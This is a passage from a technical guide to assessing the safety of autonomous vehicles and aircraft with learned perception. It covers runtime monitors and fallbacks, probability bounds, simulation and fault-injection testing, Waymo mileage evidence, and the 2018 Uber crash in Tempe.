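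In a variation called certified control, the untrusted main controller must give the monitor evidence that its action is safe, and the monitor only checks that evidence. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) summarises this proposal by Jackson and colleagues. The controller might, for example, submit the lidar measurements showing that the lane is clear. Checking evidence is often easier than finding it, although the monitor still depends on the lidar.

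Independent sensors can also measure something simpler than where pedestrians are. If engineers know that a camera-based detector performs badly in poor light, the monitor can use a light sensor to flag when the detector's output is less reliable. This works only for conditions that somebody has identified and can measure, so it would not help when the detector misses a pedestrian on a sunny day.

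### Simple obstacle detection

Like the radar channel discussed earlier, a monitor only has to establish that something solid is in the way. Conventional software can do this with lidar. Perception Simplex, the predecessor of the design by Bansal and colleagues, groups lidar points into objects without any learned component. Its developers derived a condition under which it is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x:

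y ≥ k·x + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the software's settings. If k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 metres, the system always detects an obstacle half a metre tall from 40 metres away, and the stopping condition with the dry-road figures above allows a speed of 67 km/h. If the car also has to stop for objects 30 centimetres tall, detection is certain only within 20 metres and the limit drops to 44 km/h. An assessor can check such a limit on paper, but can't check a neural network's detection range that way.

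Perception Simplex brakes to a full stop for anything it classifies as too close, even in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues made it less cautious in Synergistic Simplex by letting the safety layer use lane boundaries from the learned model. With this change, the car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane and ignores anything farther to the side.

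Three versions were each tested ten times per situation in a simulator with no other traffic. In every run, the learned model was made to drive as if the obstacle were not there.

| Version | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Trips completed, obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

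With the obstacle in their lane, both protected cars stopped and stayed there, so neither finished its trip. In a separate experiment with a different planner, the safety layer reported the missed obstacle to the planner instead of only braking, and the car completed 29 of 39 trips.

The proof assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles. It extends to vehicles moving away, so it suits a motorway with separated carriageways, but it does not cover a pedestrian stepping off the pavement.

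Using the learned lane boundaries also adds risk, because Synergistic Simplex protects less than its predecessor, Perception Simplex, when the model both gets the lanes wrong and misses the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues describe the added risk as marginal, but their formula does not guarantee that. Suppose a lane error has a 0.2 probability of causing an unsafe outcome by itself and a 0.5 probability of misleading the safety layer, and that an uncorrected missed obstacle always causes an unsafe outcome. When both errors occur, the probability of an unsafe outcome is 0.2 with Perception Simplex and 0.6 with Synergistic Simplex. Both outputs come from one end-to-end model in these experiments, so an assessor should not assume that such double errors are rare.

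Aniculaesei and colleagues built a similar check into a full-size delivery vehicle. Software calculates a zone around the vehicle from its speed and steering angle, and the vehicle makes an emergency stop if the lidar detects an obstacle inside that zone. The team drove it at a stationary obstacle at roughly 5 to 20 km/h and adjusted the settings until it always stopped at least a metre short. The tests show the method can work at low speed, but the team tuned it on the track where they tested it and did not test moving obstacles. Even detecting whether an obstacle was present took some interpretation, because the software had to filter out false lidar points and did not always reliably separate the ground from objects.

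### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor assesses whether the learned component is likely to interpret the scene correctly, rather than assessing the scene itself. An out-of-distribution detector compares each input with the component's training data and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. Unfamiliar inputs, such as the Chinese and rare European traffic signs in the example by Hodge and colleagues, may lie outside or inside the operating domain.

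These detectors are useful but weak as the only protection. Fenn and colleagues note that many are themselves learned, which brings back the circularity. They add that it is hard to specify a monitor for inputs that resemble the training data but still make the model fail. Suppose unfamiliar images cause 40% of missed pedestrians and the detector recognises 90% of such images. The detector can then warn of at most 36% of the misses.

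False alarms further limit the monitor's usefulness. If it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images from a camera that takes ten a second, it raises 360 false alarms an hour. Waiting for several flagged images in a row would reduce that number but delay the response. An alarm indicates only that something is unusual, so the fallback has to be safe whatever is ahead.

Designers can combine methods. Aniculaesei and colleagues describe a pedestrian-braking system by Borg and colleagues that pairs a learned detector of unfamiliar images with fixed rules, such as checking that the perceived scene obeys the laws of physics. To handle a blocked camera, Aniculaesei and colleagues' own vehicle uses a simpler check that rejects images that are not sharp enough. They tested it by covering the lens with a piece of cloth, and an assessor can test such a check the same way.

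### A simple channel that may be perfect

Even a simple monitor may contain a design error, and testing can hardly prove that two channels fail independently. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012), Bev Littlewood and John Rushby get round this difficulty by asking how likely it is that the simple channel can fail at all, rather than how often it fails.

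Let p be the probability that the main channel fails in a random encounter, and q the probability that the simple channel is not perfect. "Perfect" means that no design error will ever make it fail in the operating domain. Then

P(both fail) ≤ p · q

Both channels can fail together only if the main channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Whether the simple channel is perfect was settled when it was built and is the same in every encounter. A failure of the main channel in one encounter therefore gives no information about whether the simple channel is perfect, and the two probabilities can be multiplied. If a learned main channel misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and an assessor is 99% confident that the simple channel is perfect, the probability that the car misses a given pedestrian is at most 1 in 100,000.

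This step is not valid for two ordinary failure rates, because both channels may miss the same people. The bound avoids this problem by making the worst-case assumption that an imperfect channel always fails when the main one does.

An assessor might be 99% confident that a few pages of formally verified code are perfect, but nobody expects a neural network never to be wrong, so this formula doesn't help when both components are neural networks. A lidar check can be perfect only within stated limits, such as stationary obstacles above a certain height. Encounters outside those limits, hardware failures and false alarms need separate calculations.

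The assessor also has to estimate p and q, and one mistake can invalidate both estimates. If the team misunderstood what the car has to avoid, it may have built both channels to the wrong requirement. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with an extra probability C, which makes the bound roughly C + p · q. With C at 1 in 10,000, the bound in the example worsens from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 9,000. Most of the remaining risk then comes from the shared requirements, so further work on either channel would hardly reduce it.

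### False alarms

The developers of the F-16 system ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second, and "prevent collisions" third. Hobbs and colleagues explain that pilots could switch the system off. One pilot thought that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably be enough to make them do it. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the engineers decided that the system should intervene only with less than 1.5 seconds left.

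How many false alarms are acceptable depends on their consequences. A lift door that reopens when nobody is there is a small nuisance, but a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind.

Suppose a learned driving function would cause a serious collision once in 100,000 hours, or 10 in a million per hour, and a monitor prevents 99% of those collisions. The remaining risk from the driving function is 0.1 in a million per hour. The monitor makes ten checks a second and wrongly triggers the brakes in one check out of a million, or about once in 28 hours. If one needless stop in 10,000 causes a serious collision, false alarms add 3.6 in a million per hour. The monitor still reduces the total risk by almost two thirds, to 3.7 in a million per hour, but false alarms cause 97% of what is left. A developer who left them out would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of 37.

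### Unsafe switching

Control can switch rapidly back and forth between the untrusted controller and the fallback. For example, the fallback brakes until the car is safe, the untrusted controller resumes and accelerates, and the monitor intervenes again. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this wears out machinery and causes abrupt movements. Designers can prevent it by latching the fallback, which then keeps control until a separate release condition is met. The F-16 system continues its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground. In the delivery vehicle, only a human safety driver can release the emergency stop.

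Sometimes several parts have to switch to their fallbacks together. When the rover's mission planner sends it back to the charging station, the planner relies on the navigation software to get it there within an energy budget. Only the navigation software's fallback, which retraces the recorded path, is guaranteed to stay within that budget. Phan and colleagues therefore connect the two monitors with a direct signal. If each part switched independently, the rover could run out of power on a detour even if the planner had sent it back in time.

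A switch can also act on bad information. A faulty navigation unit could lead the F-16 system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore monitors its inputs and stays inactive when one has failed. It also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up would be dangerous. For each fallback, an assessor should look for a list of situations in which it must not start.

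### Fallbacks that are not safe everywhere

Under the stopping condition, a stationary car counts as safe. That may hold in a traffic jam, but not on a railway crossing or just beyond a blind bend. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its fallback may be to circle in clear airspace. Moving out of the way is not always better than stopping. In San Francisco in 2023, after a collision, a robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian still underneath it.

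For each kind of place in the operating domain, the assessor can ask where the fallback would leave the vehicle and how long it could stay there. For the delivery vehicle, Aniculaesei and colleagues planned a case in which a narrow road triggers an emergency stop, and the remote safety driver then allows the vehicle to continue at a lower speed with a smaller protected zone. The driver gets the vehicle moving by weakening its protection, so the safety argument also has to cover the driver's judgement and the radio link.

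Fallbacks can conflict. An aircraft may have one fallback that avoids the ground and another that keeps it out of a no-fly zone, and a climb to avoid the ground may take it into the zone. Hobbs and colleagues describe designs that deal with the most urgent danger first and others that search for a manoeuvre that satisfies all limits. The first kind is easier to verify part by part, but it may sometimes let the aircraft violate the less urgent limit.

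Some designs use a more complex fallback. An unverified planner proposes escape paths, and the monitor accepts one only if a calculation shows that it stays clear of danger and ends in a known safe state. If the planner later finds no new path, the vehicle follows the last accepted one. The safety proof depends on the monitor's prediction, and a path that was clear when accepted may be blocked a second later.

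### Replacing the learned part behind a monitor

Developers retrain learned components often, and repeating a full assessment each time would be slow and expensive. Runtime assurance could avoid this repetition. According to Hobbs and colleagues, engineers do not have to repeat the verification when they change the main controller, although they should still have some confidence in that controller.

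Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when this promise holds. They show that a common kind of monitor breaks it. Suppose a monitor tests each proposed path separately and wrongly accepts an unsafe one 5% of the time. A planner that receives a refusal simply proposes another path. If all its proposals are unsafe and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that one gets through is

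1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

after k proposals. This is 40% for 10 proposals and 92% for 50. A retrained planner that tries more paths could therefore make the car much less safe, although nobody has touched the monitor.

The remedy is to have the monitor calculate the whole set of acceptable actions before it looks at any proposal. What counts is the probability that this set contains even one unsafe action. Wan and colleagues prove that limiting this probability is both necessary and sufficient to limit the risk of carrying out an unsafe proposal from any planner, even a malicious one. For the safety of the whole system, the planner must also have no other route to the steering and brakes, and the fallback must work from every state that the monitor permits. The risk over a whole trip is then at most the sum of three parts:

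- the probability that the monitor's estimate of the surroundings is wrong at any time during the trip;
- the probability, added up over all checks, that it accepts an action its own estimate does not support;
- the probability that the argument for the fallback is wrong.

The second part disappears if the monitor uses a fixed calculation instead of a statistical test to compare actions with its estimate. This matters because small errors accumulate over repeated checks. A test that runs ten times a second and is wrong once in a million checks contributes an error probability of up to 3.6% per hour.

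A monitor may estimate 13 quantities, such as positions and speeds, each with a range that contains the true value 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all 13 ranges contain their true values at once only 51% of the time.

Better calculation cannot replace missing information. Imagine a parked van that may or may not hide a child. Passing it at 50 km/h is safe in one case and not in the other. Let α be the probability that the monitor permits the pass when the child is there, and β the probability that it refuses when nobody is there. Let δ measure how well the sensors can distinguish the two cases, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Wan and colleagues prove that

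α + β + δ ≥ 1

If the van hides the child completely, δ is 0, and a monitor that permits the dangerous pass at most 1% of the time must block at least 99% of harmless passes. If the sensors pick up faint clues and δ is 0.3, it must block at least 69%. A better planner or monitor can't get around this limit with the same sensors.

The car can still pass the van safely if it slows to a speed that is safe in both cases, or if engineers show in advance that nobody can be there, for instance because of a fence. It can also stop. But developers may be tempted to relax a monitor that refuses so often. Letting it waive the check whenever the planner reports high confidence would be especially bad, since a retrained planner may report high confidence in everything.

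Retraining can undermine the argument in ways that are easy to overlook. A monitor may contain a list of conditions in which the old model was weak, but the new model may have different weaknesses. In Synergistic Simplex, the safety layer uses the learned model's lane boundaries, so a new model also changes the safety layer's input.

The new model may also trigger the fallback more often. If one in 10,000 uses of the fallback ends in a serious collision and the old model triggers it once every 1,000 hours, the risk is 1 in 10 million per hour. A new model that triggers it every 10 hours raises the risk a hundredfold. The proof by Wan and colleagues covers this case only because it requires a limit on the fallback's risk that holds for every possible planner, including one that triggers the fallback constantly. If a developer has shown only that the fallback is safe enough at the old rate,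 the assessor should ask for the new rate before accepting the update.

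## Testing the assembled system

Every argument about a monitor or a fallback relies on assumed numbers, such as a brake delay of 0.3 seconds. Engineers test the assembled system to find out whether these numbers hold when the real software, sensors and brakes work together. They also find problems that nobody wrote down, such as messages that arrive late only when the computer is busy processing a crowded street scene. The analysis on paper still has to come first, because each test covers only one situation and engineers need the analysis to choose which situations to test.

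### Choosing tests from the hazards

Engineers combine each hazard with the conditions that could bring it about, and decide before the test what counts as a pass. For the car that brakes for pedestrians, part of the list might look like this:

| Hazard | Condition found in the analysis | Test | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not brake for a pedestrian | A parked van hides the person | Vary the van's distance, the walking speed and the light | The car stops in time wherever that is physically possible |
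| Brakes hard for nothing | A person waits at the kerb | Vary the person's posture and distance from the road | No braking above 2 m/s² |
| Releases the brakes too early | The detector loses the person for a few frames | Delete the person from the detector's list | The brakes stay on |
| Loses a channel unnoticed | The camera cable breaks | Disconnect the camera during an approach | An alarm within 0.3 seconds, and the radar still stops the car |

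An assessor can use such a list to find hazards that no test covers, and tests that address no hazard and may be there only because they were easy to run. Zheng and colleagues consider tests chosen for the variety of their inputs to be weak evidence about a system's safety. They prefer to test whether the system's behaviour conforms to a formal specification, and to use any failures to correct the models behind the safety proofs.

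### Simulating a scenario

Most of these tests can start in a simulator, where a collision costs nothing. A closed-loop simulation repeats the same cycle many times a second:

1. The simulator generates what the sensors would measure from the car's current position.
2. The driving software processes these data and sends commands to the steering and brakes.
3. A model of the vehicle calculates how the car moves in response.
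4. The simulator moves the other road users, some of which react to the car.

At the end of a simulated run, engineers record whether the car hit anything and how close it came. Some simulators skip the sensor data and give the planner the true positions of all objects, which is much faster but leaves perception untested.

A scenario with six adjustable quantities and ten values for each has a million variants. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) estimates that a million simulated runs of an aircraft on a runway, at six seconds each, would take about 70 days. Engineers therefore often use a program to search for the variants in which the system fails.

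### Searching for failures

A common search method gives each run a score, such as the smallest distance between car and pedestrian. The program tries some variants of a scenario at random, slightly changes the ones with the lowest scores, and repeats this until it finds collisions. The method can miss a failure surrounded by safe variants if their scores don't fall as they get closer to it.

Chakraborty and colleagues studied a version of TaxiNet, a neural network that uses camera images to estimate a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. A simple controller steers by these estimates. The researchers placed the aircraft at about a million positions and headings in a flight simulator and recorded the steering command at each. Using these commands and the equations of motion, they worked backwards from the aircraft leaving the runway to calculate all the starting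 states that would lead to this failure. The whole calculation took about 15 hours.

In one failure, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. This happened in the morning but not at night, when the marking was too dark to see. From other starting points, the aircraft failed only at night, because the centreline was too dark. A tester who assumed that night is always harder would have missed the first failure.

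The size of the network's error did not predict these failures well, because the controller corrected some large errors while some small ones took the aircraft off the runway. Comparing five copies of the network trained from different starting values did not help much either, because all five agreed on a wrong answer in some dangerous states.

A search program is designed to generate test runs that are likely to fail, so an assessor should not treat 200 collisions in 1,000 runs as a 20% failure rate. To estimate the risk, engineers have to weight each failing variant by how often it occurs in the operating domain. A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety unless the same search can find faults that engineers have planted.

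### From error rates to the chance of a hazard

Engineers can measure how often the network makes each kind of error and put these rates into a model of the whole system, instead of simulating every image. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for Boeing's experimental TaxiNet system. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and must not turn more than 35° away from it.

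The researchers divided the aircraft's position into five zones (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and its heading into three (straight, left and right). They then ran the network on 11,108 images with known answers. The table shows how the network classified the heading.

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
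| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table covers the position. At each step in the model, the network draws a reading at random from these tables, the controller steers straight, left or right, and the aircraft moves to its next zone. A model checker adds up the probabilities of all sequences that end off the taxiway.

Starting on the centreline and pointing straight, the aircraft needs at least three wrong steps to leave the taxiway, so this case can be followed by hand. It can leave on the right as follows:

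1. The controller wrongly turns right, with probability 0.266. The usual reason is that the network reads "straight" as "left" and the controller corrects a turn that never happened.
2. The aircraft is now right of the centreline and pointing right. With probability 0.199, the controller goes straight when it should steer back.
3. The aircraft is now far to the right. With probability 0.172, the controller goes straight again and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

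The probability of the whole sequence is

0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 = 0.0091

The same sequence on the left has probabilities of 0.121, 0.028 and 0.016, which multiply to 0.00006. The left and right sequences together give a 0.91% chance of leaving the taxiway within three steps. About 99% of that risk is on the right, because the network recognises a left heading almost every time but a right heading about half the time. Engineers who saw only the network's average accuracy would not know where to improve it.

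Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a runtime monitor that inspects the network's internal activity. On a separate set of images, they found patterns associated with errors of more than 1 metre or 5°. If an image produces one of these patterns, the monitor rejects it and the system takes another, up to ten times before giving up. The hazard probabilities below follow from the published error rates for a run of three steps.

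| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Images rejected | None | 18% |
| Position read correctly | 62% | 66% |
| Heading read correctly | 70% | 76% |
| Aircraft leaves the taxiway | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Aircraft turns too far | 1.7% | 0.76% |

A modest gain in accuracy more than halves the probability of each hazard, because each hazard requires several errors in a row and each error is now less likely. Even a 0.40% probability in three steps would be far too high for an aircraft in service. But the system is experimental and the zones are coarse, so the comparison between the columns is more informative than the individual numbers.

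An assessor would have to check the assumptions behind the analysis. One is that errors at successive steps are independent once the aircraft's state is known. If all three errors in the sequence instead occurred only in the 30% of runs with poor light, while their average rates stayed the same, the chance of leaving the taxiway would be about 11 times as high, or 10%.

The monitor's retries have the same weakness, because successive images are nearly alike and their rejections may not be independent. If each new image independently had an 18% chance of rejection, ten rejections in a row would happen about three times in 100 million. If one rejection always led to nine more, the system would give up at 18% of steps.

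The error rates also apply only to the mix of conditions in which they were measured. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate error tables for bright and dark images. When the aircraft was on the centreline and pointing straight, the network classified bright images correctly 964 times and as a turn to one side 44 times. For dark images, the counts were 499 and 621. Engineers should therefore run the model separately for each condition.

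Finally, the error rates are only estimates from 11,108 images. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the hazard probabilities, but within a two-hour limit their tool could do this only for runs as short as the one worked through here.

### What the safer versions of TaxiNet give up

A system model can also show how likely a monitor is to intervene. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the same aircraft but leaves out the network. It uses the controller and the aircraft's movements to calculate which sequences of readings can never lead to a hazard, however wrong the readings are. A monitor that allows only these sequences guarantees safety within the model. However, the probability that it has intervened approaches 1 as the run gets longer, so the guarantee is useful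 only with a fallback that can handle frequent interruptions.

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) have the network output a set of possible states instead of a single one, calibrated to contain the true state with a chosen probability. Their monitor permits an action only if it is safe for every state in the set. When the chosen probability was 95%, a simulated taxiing robot failed less often and completed more runs than it did without this protection. At 99% and above, the sets grew so large that the robot often had no permitted action, and it completed fewer runs than the unprotected robot.

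They also proved a limit on the risk, but it applies only to a system that perceives perfectly and never gets stuck. If each permitted action may carry a risk of up to λ, the chance of a failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With their strictest setting, λ = 0.1, that limit is 96% after 30 steps. An assessor should always calculate such a limit with actual numbers before relying on it.

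Chakraborty and colleagues used the failures from their search to train a monitor that recognises dangerous images. Each time it flags an image, the aircraft slows by 0.01 m/s. This reduced the share of starting states that are unsafe from 25.75% to 14.83%. The share counts every state equally, including positions near the runway's edge that an aircraft rarely reaches, so it is not the chance of an accident. Slowing is gradual. At 25 images a second, an aircraft moving at 5 m/s takes 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop even if every image is flagged, which may be one reason so many states remain unsafe.

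The monitor was set to catch 99.5% of dangerous images. On one runway that it had not been trained on, it caught about 98%. On another, it caught 99.9% but misclassified more than a quarter of all images, nearly all of them safe ones that it flagged as dangerous. The statistical guarantee behind the 99.5% holds only for images like those used to set the threshold, so the only way to find out how the monitor would perform on new runways was to test it on them.

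### Injecting faults

Some failures are too rare to wait for, so engineers cause them deliberately. *An Integrated System Design and Safety Framework for Model-based Safety Assessment* (Krishnan, 2021) took the failures listed in an FMEA of a collision warning system and injected them into a simulated car. The simulations followed three scenarios that the US road safety agency uses to test such systems, and a run without faults served as the reference.

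In the first scenario, the car approached a stopped vehicle, and 12 of the 43 injected failures caused the system to violate at least one of its safety goals. In nine cases, the warning came less than 2.1 seconds before the collision, the minimum in the agency's test. In two others, the car would have passed that test but warned earlier than in the reference run, which violated a separate safety goal. When the vehicle ahead was braking, 13 failures reduced the warning time to less than that scenario's minimum of 2.4 seconds.

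Engineers should also inject the errors that a learned component can make when nothing is broken. For example, they can delete a pedestrian from the detector's output for more and more frames until the car fails to stop in time, then compare that number of frames with a calculated limit. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 20.2 metres to stop. If the pedestrian is 40 metres away, the detector can miss her for 1.4 seconds, or 14 frames at ten frames a second, and the car can still stop in time. If the assembled car hits her after a gap of only 8 frames, some part is adding a delay of about 0.6 seconds that the calculation omits.

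Fault injection works well for checking that a protection does what its designers intended. However, it covers only the faults that somebody has listed, and it does not show how often they occur.

### Track tests and the credibility of the simulator

Closed-track tests use the car's real tyres, brakes and sensors, with a dummy in place of the pedestrian. Each run takes minutes to set up, so a test series is small. If the car stops in all 30 runs of a scenario, its failure rate in that scenario is below about 10% with 95% confidence, but typical safety targets are far lower. Track tests are more useful for measuring quantities that the analysis assumes, such as the brake delay or the distance at which the radar first detects a dummy.

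Engineers can also use track tests to judge how far to trust the simulator, by repeating each run in simulation and comparing the results. Suppose the real car stops up to 1.2 metres closer to the dummy than the simulated one. A simulated car that stops 1 metre short has then not clearly passed, because the real car could hit the dummy, and engineers should require a larger margin. The comparison is valid only for conditions like those on the track, so good agreement on dry asphalt at 50 km/h is not evidence that the simulator is accurate on wet cobblestones.

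Synthetic sensor data are harder to judge than braking, because a network may respond differently to a synthetic image that looks real to a person. Running the network on both real and synthetic images is a better check than inspecting them by eye. For a taxiing aircraft and an emergency-braking car, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) compares the network's estimates from different sources of images with the true position or distance, and plots the middle estimate and the spread. The spread matters because images with too little variation would make the system look steadier than it is.

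Equal error rates on real and synthetic images are not enough either, because the detector may miss different people in each. Suppose it misses 50 of 1,000 people in real images and 50 in synthetic copies of the same scenes, but only 5 people are in both groups. Then 45 of the 50 failures in simulation do not occur in the real images, and a search for dangerous scenarios would lead engineers to work on problems that the real car does not have.

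How realistic a simulated image must be depends on the network. Chakraborty and colleagues found that clouds made little difference to TaxiNet because the software blurs each image before the network processes it, but the brightness of a painted marking determined whether the aircraft stayed on the runway. A simulator that drew this marking slightly too faint would have hidden the failure.

Synthetic data can also make a test too easy. The images used to train and test TaxiNet came from simulation, so a good result may partly mean that the network has learned the simulator's peculiarities. Scarbro and colleagues moved further from the real system by using a small wheeled robot on a simulated taxiway instead of an aircraft. That is reasonable for trying out a method, but their failure probabilities are not evidence of how often an aircraft would fail. An assessor should therefore ask for a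 comparison with real images from the operating domain, broken down by condition, before accepting any rate obtained in simulation.

### Proof by mileage

Testing on public roads exposes the system to situations that no one thought to simulate. Developers usually begin with a safety driver who can take over, or they run the software without giving it control of the car and compare its decisions with the human driver's. The second method is safe, but it is an open-loop test, so the software's decisions do not affect what happens next. Only driving without human help shows the consequences of those decisions, and developers must decide how much of it is enough.

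If a car has fatal crashes at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−rm). This chance falls to 5% when

m = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

A fleet that drives about 3/r miles without a fatal crash has shown, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is below r deaths per mile. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this to the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and arrives at 275 million miles. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Meeting the requirement shows only that the fleet is no worse than the average driver.

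In 2016, a distance of 275 million miles seemed out of reach. Waymo, which runs one of the largest driverless fleets, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million through March, so the fleet was covering about 17 million miles a month and must have passed 275 million early in July.

The company compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

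| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The comparison puts deaths and serious injuries in one category, so it does not directly answer Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths. It does test whether serious crashes, including fatal ones, are less frequent than with human drivers, which takes fewer miles to show. Human drivers have 0.21 such crashes per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would be enough to show a lower rate with 95% confidence. Waymo's percentages imply about 3 such crashes in 271.3 million miles, where human drivers would have had 58. The true rate is therefore below 0.029 per million miles with 95% confidence, about a seventh of the human rate.

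An independent study of about 50 million of Waymo's miles also found a lower crash rate than that of human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

This is strong evidence that the fleet has been safer than the average driver where it operates, but it does not extend to other conditions. The cars drive only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) notes, and Waymo's cities get little or no snow. The human figures include drunk and tired drivers, so the comparison does not show whether the cars are safer than an attentive driver. The improvement also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93% rarer than for human drivers, while rear-end injury crashes were only 48% rarer.

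### What an update does to the record

All these miles are evidence only about the software versions that drove them. Waymo itself uses the record to check its safety in hindsight, and decides separately before each release whether the new version is ready.

If the company released a new version every month, each would drive about 17 million miles before being replaced. That is just enough to show a lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers have, provided none occurs. Deaths are too rare to compare this way, even with a fleet of this size, because a single version would need about 16 months to drive the required 275 million miles.

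Miles driven by earlier versions still count as evidence for a new version if engineers can show a limit on how much more dangerous it might be. If they can show that it is at most twice as dangerous as its predecessors, the upper limit on serious crashes rises from 0.029 to 0.058 per million miles, which is still well below the human rate of 0.21. The new version could be about seven times as dangerous before the upper limit reached the human rate. For a fleet only slightly safer than human drivers, a small change could invalidate the evidence that it is safer.

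Repeating the old tests is not enough to show such a limit. Chakraborty and colleagues retrained TaxiNet on the failures they had found, and the number of unsafe states fell by 20%. On one runway, however, the retrained network did worse than the original from some starting positions. Retesting only the scenarios that had failed before would have shown the improvement but not this decline. After an update to a learned component, the assessor should ask for a new search over the whole operating domain and a list of situations where the new version does worse.

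## Design flaws that accidents exposed

Crash rates measure how often a system fails. Accident investigators can find out why by tracing a single error from the sensors to the brakes and identifying which protections were missing, switched off or ineffective. They have done this in most detail for accidents involving an Uber test car in 2018 and a Cruise robotaxi in 2023. Investigations of Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses are still under way, but some findings are public.

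In each case, it helps to distinguish the error in the perception or prediction software from how the rest of the system responded to it. Better training makes such errors rarer, but their consequences depend on the system's design.

### Tempe, 2018: a second without braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents.

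| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continued at 71 km/h |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and unknown | Alternated between the two paths | Continued |
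| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | Continued |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator took the steering wheel at 63 km/h |

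The perception software detected the woman from more than 100 metres away but never classified her as a pedestrian. The design made this error much worse, because the system discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. It then assumed that the object was standing still if it was unknown, or would follow its lane if it was classified as a vehicle or bicycle. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers almost 6 metres in the 4.1 seconds between the first detection and the moment she was partly in the car's lane. If the system had kept the earlier positions, they would have shown that something was crossing the road, even without a correct classification.

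Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because by default the software did not predict that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a person's observed movement, and only while it continued to classify the person as a pedestrian.

The next flaw was in the rules for emergencies. The system limited its braking to 7 m/s² and the build-up of braking to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required more than this, it suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it braked hard only if braking within the limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded a warning and slowed gradually.

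Together, these rules meant that the car would not brake hard for an obstacle that it recognised late and that stayed in the car's lane. The one-second delay began only when the permitted braking was no longer enough to avoid a collision, and the car moved about 20 metres closer during it. An assessor could have calculated from the design when this would happen. At 72 km/h, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted limit, and the car needs about 42 metres to stop, which it would cover in 2.1 seconds without braking. If the car recognised a collision less than 2.1 seconds ahead, it relied on the operator to avoid it. In Tempe, it recognised the collision 1.2 seconds and about 22 metres before impact.

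Removing the delay alone would have helped little. If the car had started braking immediately within its limits, it would still have hit the woman at about 56 km/h, assuming no delay in the brakes themselves. With the limit of 20 m/s³ on how quickly braking builds up, which Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 37 km/h. An assessor therefore has to examine such limits together.

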